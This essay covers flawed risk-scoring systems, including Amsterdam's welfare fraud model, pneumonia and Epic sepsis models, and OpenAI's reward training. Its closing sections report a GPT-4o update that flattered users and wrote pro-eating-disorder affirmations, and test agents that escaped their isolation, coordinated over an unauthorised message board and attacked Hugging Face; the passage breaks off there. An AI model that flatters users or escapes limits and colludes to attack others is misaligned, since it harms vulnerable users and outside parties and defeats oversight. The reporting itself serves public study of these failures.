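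Dutch probation officers used the OxRec tool about 44,000 times a year. In February 2026, the Dutch justice inspectorate reported that the software had applied the formula for prisoners to suspects and vice versa. About a quarter of the resulting recommendations misjudged the risk, according to the press release on Privacy-Web. The inspectorate also found that the tool used variables that could lead to discrimination, and that its data on Swedish prisoners was 16 to 24 years old, which is a likely source of distribution shift. Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, told NL Times that the errors arose when others installed the formulas in the local system. The probation service decided to pause the tool.

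Choosing between definitions of fairness is of little use if nobody has checked that the software runs the right formula, and outsiders often cannot check. Poland has spent more than a year introducing a risk tool called PSORR, whose results affect prisoners' chances of early release. In December 2025 the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights asked the justice ministry for the tool's source code, the weight of each factor, and its false positive and false negative rates. The ministry did not provide them, and the foundation complained to a court at the end of July 2026. The court had not yet set a hearing date when Rzeczpospolita's *Najniższe ryzyko recydywy to 20 proc. Tak działa algorytm oceniający więźniów* reported the complaint.

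## Welfare fraud in Amsterdam: a fairness correction that did not last into use

Amsterdam disclosed far more about its welfare algorithm than Poland's justice ministry has about PSORR, partly because earlier Dutch systems had ended in scandal. Until 2020 the national benefits office used a self-learning model to choose which childcare and rent benefits to check. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, notes that the model could select people by characteristics such as nationality. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, says that officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and that the government resigned in 2021.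 Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients for fraud risk from 2017 to 2021, according to *rotterdam risk score*. In 2023 Lighthouse Reports and WIRED found that Rotterdam's model was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested for such bias.

### What Smart Check predicted

Amsterdam's welfare department began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. At the time, caseworkers read every application for benefits and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator.

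Amsterdam planned for Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that the city could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The city projected that the system would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Applicants who receive too much have to repay the excess, so the city presented early checks as a protection against debt, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025).

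The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. It did not use sex, nationality or age, and the designers left out postcodes because they can indicate ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a contribution from each input, so that staff could see which inputs raised a score. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

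The labels came from 3,400 past investigations and recorded whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which is broader than fraud and includes honest mistakes. The city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that applying the label was partly subjective. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that the model could learn caseworkers' past biases, just as a hiring model can learn recruiters' biases.

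The records also covered only people already chosen for investigation, whereas Smart Check would have to score everyone who applied. More than half of the people in the records had the investigation-worthy label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the welfare population.

### The city's measure of fairness

Amsterdam wanted the burden of wrongful investigations to fall evenly on different groups, so it compared their false positive shares. A group's false positive share is the number of people wrongly flagged in the group divided by the number of people in the group. The false positive rate instead divides by the number of people in the group with nothing to investigate.

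The city considered the false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are wrong. It rejected this measure as too concerned with the efficiency of the predictions and too little with the harm to vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports calculated all these measures for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
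| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

As with COMPAS, which group the model treated worse depends on the measure. Non-Dutch applicants were 29 per cent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged according to the city's measure, and 70 per cent more likely according to the false positive rate. But among the applicants who were flagged, a higher share of the Dutch had been flagged wrongly.

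The figures imply that staff considered about 47 per cent of the Dutch applications and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating. This difference makes the city's measure less protective than it sounds. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 per cent of all applicants in each group, a non-Dutch applicant whose application was not worth investigating would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

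The measure does have a practical advantage, because staff can calculate it by checking only the people the model flags. To calculate the false positive rate, they would also need to know how many unflagged people had nothing to investigate.

### The first version

The city first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants.

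Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. (In *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*, an earlier Openresearch.amsterdam study of another model, the city followed the national statistics bureau in counting Africa, Latin America, Turkey and most of Asia as non-Western.) Men were 14 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. Both differences occurred even though nationality and sex were left out of the inputs.

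The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

### Reweighting the past investigations

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. They turned to reweighting, which makes some training records count more than others. A common way to set the weights starts by calculating how many records would have each combination of nationality and label if the two were unrelated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has records of 1,000 investigations, 600 of people with a Western nationality and 400 of people with a non-Western one. Of these records, 45 per cent in the Western group are labelled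 investigation-worthy, compared with 60 per cent in the non-Western group and 51 per cent overall.

| | Actual records | Records if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 270 | 306 | 1.13 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 330 | 294 | 0.89 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 204 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 160 | 196 | 1.23 |

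The third column applies the overall rate of 51 per cent to both groups, so the first entry is 51 per cent of 600. Dividing it by the actual number, 270, gives the weight of 1.13. Training then multiplies the error on each record by that record's weight. An error on a non-Western applicant with nothing to investigate now counts 1.23 times as much as before.

In the weighted records, 51 per cent of each group is investigation-worthy, so an input that helped the model only because it indicated nationality no longer improves its predictions. The weights are used only during training, so the finished model can score new applicants without knowing their nationality.

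Amsterdam's weights moved in the same directions as those in the example. After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share in tests, and so did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In the city's tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved more scrutiny. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, said the project could continue because the model was fair.

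But the correction covered only nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, and the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city missed the effect on parents because its bias analysis left out whether applicants had children.

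The city claimed in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and chose cases better than staff did. These claims date from before the pilot but are still in the entry, which now lists the algorithm as out of use.

### The live pilot

Smart Check scored 1,582 real applications between April and August 2023, according to Çapkurt, who draws on the city's final evaluation. It flagged 408 of them, or 26 per cent. The application form included information about the algorithm and a way to opt out, but nobody opted out.

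After a flag, staff worked through a checklist of six questions before deciding whether to open a full investigation. One question was whether the model's three most important data points clearly suggested a problem. The city wanted the checklist to stop staff from simply looking for reasons to agree with the model. Officials in the childcare affair had told the accounting firm PwC that they may have searched especially hard for evidence to confirm high risk scores.

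In the pilot, women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. Both differences reversed those in the first version and matched the caseworkers' biases. Applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged.

Sources disagree on how well the model found cases that needed investigation. The journalists concluded that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding such cases. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's evaluation concluded that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the Amsterdam personal data commission that approved the project, also reports that the model chose cases more effectively than the manual process.

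The pilot was poorly designed to settle this. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but according to the procedure in the city's evaluation, screening staff checked only the applications the model flagged. The others went to income consultants, who could still refer them for investigation. If the consultants overlooked a problem, it would not have counted as one the model missed.

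In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city could not rule out bias "with certainty". On 17 April 2024 council members agreed to end the project. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Why the correction may have failed

The model flagged too many applicants because more than half of its training records were investigation-worthy. An applicant with no unusual features would therefore score about 0.5, and a small sign of risk could push the score past the threshold of 0.56. If only 7 per cent of the population needs investigating, the same applicant should score far lower. This mismatch between the training data and the population is a distribution shift. The city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold, but that would not necessarily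 have made the errors equal across groups.

Chance could explain some of the new bias. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a gap of 22 per cent would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. The 95 per cent confidence interval for women's risk of being wrongly flagged would run from 6 per cent below men's to nearly 60 per cent above it, so the true difference could be zero. If three quarters of the flags were wrong, the same gap would be on the borderline of statistical significance. Seldonian algorithms allow for this uncertainty before they return a solution.

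Chance is a weaker explanation for the whole change since the earlier tests, in which men were wrongly flagged more often than women. The earlier result falls outside the interval in the example, although it was also uncertain. Overcorrection for nationality is unlikely to have been the only cause, because the difference between men and women also reversed. The team had not tried to correct that difference, and it had remained after reweighting in the tests.

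The applicants may have changed. The pilot took place more than a year after the last test applications, and reweighting had balanced nationality and the label only among people the city had previously investigated. If the inputs were related to errors differently among the new applicants, the same weights could produce a different pattern of mistakes. But the earlier tests used ordinary applications too, so the difference between investigated people and all applicants cannot by itself explain the change in results between the tests and the pilot.

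Inconsistent labels are at least as plausible a cause. Experts judged the flagged applications in the first test, but in the pilot screening staff judged them using a checklist, and their decisions affected the applicants. If these staff were more likely to accept a flag on a foreign applicant than on a Dutch one, fewer foreign applicants would count as wrongly flagged. The model could then seem biased against Dutch applicants even if its scores had not changed. This is only a possibility, but the city had already found that its caseworkers' errors differed by nationality and sex.

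None of these explanations is needed to account for the effect on parents, because it appeared before the pilot. Reweighting reduced the influence of inputs linked to nationality, which gave other inputs more influence on who was flagged. Some of these other inputs were probably more common among parents. The city could have found this problem without putting any more applicants through the model.

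The evidence about the correction has weaknesses. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote tests that officials ran on the real data, and it received only totals. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test records. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding error, though they led to the same conclusions.

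The city might have found the cause with a longer pilot. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. To learn much from the extra time, the city would have needed to have caseworkers judge the same applications without seeing the scores, and to fully check a random sample of the applications the model had not flagged.

### Whether the city should have tried

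The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, had opposed the project long before the pilot. In March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment because it infringed citizens' fundamental rights. The council argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data was disproportionate. In response, the city removed age and some other inputs but continued the project.

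Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected to reweighting in particular. Equal results for migrants as a whole could hide discrimination against migrant women, and correcting that could leave migrant women in certain neighbourhoods worse off. Each smaller group also has fewer records, so its error rate is harder to measure. In November 2023 he recommended ending the project because the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk. He suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people entitled to benefits who had not applied.

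Groot Wassink told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that revealed enormous bias. Çapkurt thinks he set an impossible standard, because nobody can rule out bias with certainty. In her view, the city should have decided how much bias was acceptable and how to minimise the worst kinds. That would have given the city a standard for deciding whether the pilot had passed.

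Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping it meant returning to caseworkers with biases of their own. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than staff whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. These are good arguments against treating the old process as a safe default, but weaker arguments for Smart Check, because the pilot didn't clearly show that the model was either fairer or better at finding errors.

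Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing system discriminated but did not want the model. Better test results might not have changed her mind. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which safeguards such as a right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not overcome their basic opposition to it. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argues that such systems work only when people accept them. Some researchers want those affected to have more say in what counts as fair.

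Dutch authorities can still use risk profiling. In October 2024 the national data protection authority set out five conditions for doing so without a specific law. These include investigating and addressing the risk of discrimination in advance, checking regularly for discrimination during use, and ensuring meaningful human involvement before a profile has consequences. The government adopted this advice, but Çapkurt argues that it overlooks stricter requirements in human rights law. She also says it is unclear whether Amsterdam told flagged applicants why the model had selected them.

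Bodaar said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

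## Pneumonia and sepsis models that learned from doctors' actions

Amsterdam's records covered only people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate. Hospital records have a related weakness, because they show how patients fared after doctors treated them. A model trained on these records can mistake the effects of treatment for characteristics of the patients, and these errors can endanger patients of any race or sex.

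### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and safer for people who do not need a hospital bed.

One of the project's methods produced rules that people could read. From one set of records, it learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. This pattern was real in the records because doctors usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Without hospital treatment, asthma patients' risk would have been much higher than average.

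An example with invented numbers shows how a correct prediction could kill people.

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Received intensive care | 950 | 100 |
| Risk of death with intensive care | 6% | 3% |
| Risk of death without it | 30% | 12% |
| Deaths in the records | 72 | 111 |
| Risk that a model would predict | 7.2% | 11.1% |

If a hospital sent home everyone with a predicted risk of death below 10 per cent, it would send home all the patients with asthma, and about 300 of them would die instead of 72. The model correctly predicts how many patients die under the care they received in the past, but the hospital needs to know how many would die if sent home.

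This is a form of confounding by treatment. Asthma affected which treatment patients received, the treatment affected whether they died, and the model attributed the treatment's benefit to asthma. As with the hiring models, testing on held-back records would not reveal the error, because doctors had treated those patients in the same way. The error would appear only when the hospital followed the model and stopped giving patients with asthma intensive care, so that using the model caused a distribution shift.

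### Why the project rejected its most accurate model

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, as measured by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen patient who survived. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On one set of records, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted contribution from each variable. On another set, the neural network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

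The researchers never used the neural network on patients. They assumed that it had also learned that asthma lowers risk, although nobody had found the pattern inside the network. They could have corrected for asthma by removing the variable, leaving out patients with asthma, or labeling them all as deaths. But they had no way to tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and the network might then recommend sending them home.

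Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number. The project team therefore decided to continue only with readable models. They caught this dangerous solution before deployment, so the case is evidence of a risk, not of injuries to patients.

Rejecting a more accurate model can also harm patients if the simpler one misjudges more of them. But the project measured accuracy on records that already included the effects of treatment. The neural network may have been more accurate partly because it predicted those effects better, which would not help a hospital decide whom to admit.

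### A readable model of the same records

Two decades later, Caruana's team returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86 per cent had died. They used a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which has this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted risk of death and β₀ sets the average risk. Each fⱼ shows how one variable, such as age, raises or lowers the score, and a doctor can read it as a graph. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of variables. For instance, being 86 years old adds about 0.35 to the score, which would raise a 10 per cent risk to about 14 per cent.

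The model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. On this dataset, the researchers got a model they could read without giving up accuracy.

The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, which the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients received earlier or more aggressive care, but recommend checking this before editing the model. A later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, says the original neural network had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. This supports the decision to reject the network, although nobody tested it for these patterns.

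A doctor can repair the readable model by setting the asthma term to zero or changing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Retraining without the asthma variable might not be enough, because the records also include wheezing, which could partly identify the same patients. The doctor has to rely on medical knowledge to decide how much asthma should raise the score, because few of the asthma patients in the records went without intensive treatment. Varying patients' care to collect better data would usually be unethical, which is one reason to experiment on simulated patients, as researchers have done with insulin dosing.

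Another graph showed that doctors' decisions can also affect a model's inputs. Patients had a lower predicted risk if nobody had measured their blood urea nitrogen, a test related to kidney function. Doctors probably skipped the test when a patient looked healthy, so a missing result reflected their opinion of the patient.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Doctors' opinions are much less useful to a model meant to warn them about something they have missed. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives, but its first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model to warn hospitals which patients were likely to develop sepsis. By 2021 the model had 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Epic's figures in Fierce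 Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

The Epic Sepsis Model uses a form of logistic regression to give each patient a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 or 20 minutes. Its inputs include antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who led an independent evaluation, explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic labelled cases using billing codes and treated the time when a clinician intervened as the onset of sepsis. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and its training data could label patients as healthy if doctors had missed their sepsis.

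In the pneumonia records, treatment changed the label by preventing deaths. In Epic's data, doctors' actions affected both the inputs and the label. The cost label that underrated Black patients' needs also partly reflected the care people had received.

### The first outside test

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the scores from Epic's sepsis model for 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7 per cent. The AUC was 0.63, which means that when a patient with sepsis was paired with one without it, the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis in about 63 of every 100 pairs. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

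The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. The model gave an alert in 33 per cent of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 12 per cent of its alerts were right (its positive predictive value). Both figures count each hospitalisation once, however many times the score crossed the threshold.

| | Per 100 hospitalisations | Count in the study |
|---|---|---|
| **With an alert** | | **6,971** |
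| Sepsis | 12 | 843 |
| No sepsis | 88 | 6,128 |
| **With sepsis** | | **2,552** |
| Alert | 33 | 843 |
| No alert | 67 | 1,709 |

Of the 33 patients in every 100 whom the model caught, doctors had promptly given antibiotics to about 26 anyway. An alert could have made a difference for the other seven. To find one such patient, staff would have had to respond to alerts for about 38 patients, and staff who receive so many false alarms may start to ignore them.

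Other hospitals had similar results on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65, though results varied greatly between sites. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals where a good warning would be especially useful, those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

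### Scores from before doctors acted

The 2021 study could still credit the model with predicting sepsis that doctors already suspected. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2 p.m. The order causes the model to raise the patient's score at 2.15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 2.55. An ordinary test counts this as a correct prediction 40 minutes in advance, even though the doctor suspected sepsis first. Doctors who ordered antibiotics for sepsis typically did so 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria.

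In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem, which they call label leakage, in 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital. They recorded when staff first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, then measured the model's accuracy over three periods.

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged, per 100 | Correct alerts, per 100 |
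|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79 | 16 |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38 | 8 |
| Before any sign that staff were acting | 0.47 | 20 | 5 |

A hospital that looked only at the first row would think it had a good model. In the last row, which covers the time when a warning would be most useful, the model did no better than chance. When the researchers excluded only scores from after a blood culture order, the AUC was 0.53, which University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compares to a coin toss.

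Leakage may not be the only reason Epic's model did worse earlier in a stay, because less information is available then. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop more than half as large as that of Epic's model, which fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The extra drop in Epic's model suggests that it relied on doctors' suspicions, but predicting sepsis so early is also difficult.

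The studies measured how well the deployed model's scores identified sepsis, so their figures are not counts of injuries. Doctors who took the absence of an alert as reassurance could have delayed treatment for patients the model missed, and false alarms could have led doctors to prescribe unnecessary antibiotics. The studies did not measure how often either happened.

### Epic's reply

Epic called the 2021 test hypothetical. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. It also said the researchers' low threshold suited a rapid response team willing to check many patients, while doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

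A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more than 67 of every 100 cases. Changing the threshold does not affect the AUC, which measures how well the scores rank patients. Michigan's hospital also used a threshold of 6 for its real alerts, and Epic recommended values from 5 to 8. Epic's figure of 183 patients is correct, but it has to be weighed against the 6,971 hospitalisations with alerts.

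In 2024 a spokesperson argued more persuasively that hospitals should judge the model by what happens to patients. The spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had published studies in which the model cut the odds of dying from sepsis by 44 per cent and got patients antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Even a weak model could help if its alerts made staff check patients sooner. But Kamran's team cites another study in which patients did not get antibiotics any sooner, so the benefit may depend on how a hospital responds to the alerts.

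### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had adjusted it this way.

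The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. When the researchers included only scores from before staff ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC was 0.80 to 0.90. This small drop is good evidence that the new version depends much less on doctors' suspicions. Among the patients it correctly flagged, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of these orders, depending on the health system.

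False alarms remain common. When the threshold was set to catch 60 of every 100 sepsis cases, 13 to 26 of every 100 patients with an alert had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or get many more false alarms than it expected.

The test also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour and had no blood count, because the new model's scores are unreliable for them. At Michigan, this excluded 30 per cent of sepsis cases. The model caught 60 per cent of the rest, so it gave a usable warning in about 42 of every 100 cases.

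Judging a patient by one high score during a stay gives a more favorable result than judging each score as it appears. When Wong and colleagues judged every score separately over the whole stay, the AUC fell to between 0.72 and 0.83. Nurses have to decide what to do when they see a score, so the lower figure may better describe how useful the score is at the bedside.

The labels also still depend on doctors' actions. The four-system study counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient had organ damage and staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so it could not count cases that nobody treated. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, and the patient could then count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the results. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived,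 which is somewhat reassuring, but the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

The timing of the label matters too. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis that many models use as a label. A model could therefore predict this label several hours ahead and still be too late to help.

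The four-system study was not designed to test whether the new version saves lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, while more than 100 health-care organisations still used the original.

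## General-purpose AI models trained on approval and scores

A sepsis model has one task, and hospital records give at least an approximate answer for every past patient. A general-purpose language model gives advice, writes software and answers questions on any subject, and most of these requests have no recorded right answer. Developers therefore train such models partly on ratings of the models' output. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has published accounts of two cases in which this training seems to have contributed to harm. In one, a chatbot flattered its users, and in the other, AI agents attacked another company during a test.

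### Training on rewards

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages that follow a language model's initial training on existing writing. The model first learns from examples of ideal answers written by people or other models. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and a set of reward signals rates them. The combined rating is the objective function, and training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

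The signals can come from people or software. For conversations, OpenAI considers whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles, and whether users like it. For a programming task, an automatic grader can run the finished code and score it.

All of these ratings are proxies. A user may approve of bad advice, and a program may pass its tests because the model found a way to copy the answer. Researchers call the second case reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as its designers intended.

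### The update that flattered users

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as expected. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

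The new version was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says that it endorsed harmful ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

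These examples show what the model wrote, but not what people did after reading it. OpenAI acknowledged risks to mental health and a risk of emotional over-reliance, but did not estimate in either of its accounts how many users were harmed.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

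An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A user plans to put all their savings into a friend's business. One possible answer explains the risks, and the other praises the user's courage.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| User approval | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Reward with 25% of the weight on approval | 0.725 | 0.600 |
| Reward with 50% of the weight on approval | 0.65 | 0.70 |

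Suppose two teams each propose a change that moves 25 per cent of the weight from the primary signal to approval. If the company tests either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher, but with both changes the flattering answer does, so training makes flattery more likely. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and it said that each change in this update had looked beneficial on its own. The real changes were more varied than in this example, and OpenAI did not publish the weights.

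OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI published the longer account within days and described the explanation in it as an early assessment. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs data, so it is unclear how much of the flattery those data caused. OpenAI also found cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but no evidence that memory did so in general.

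### Why the checks passed

OpenAI evaluates the combined model before release, so it had a chance to catch the problem. Its standard tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally gave good results. Its safety tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users, which does not include excessive praise of ordinary users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance.

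The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But the test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and a model that training had made more agreeable could be expected to do well on these measures. Employers would have the same problem if they tested a hiring model against the decisions of the recruiters it had learned to imitate.

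Expert testers, who talk to each model before its release, came closest to finding the fault. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally but had not explicitly asked the testers to look for it. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update because the trial users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

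OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to stop a release, even if the A/B results were good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to the expert testers, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations.

The rule about stopping releases addresses the decision that went wrong. The promise to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction is less reassuring. Long-term satisfaction is also a proxy for good advice, since a person could stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that always agrees with them. OpenAI also planned to let users choose among personalities, which would give them more control but could let someone who enjoys flattery choose more of it.

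### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent is a language model that can carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can exploit a given software weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another, but some escaped these limits and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

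The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for their analysis.

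They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most were not involved. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest appear to have run on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, though with additional safeguards.

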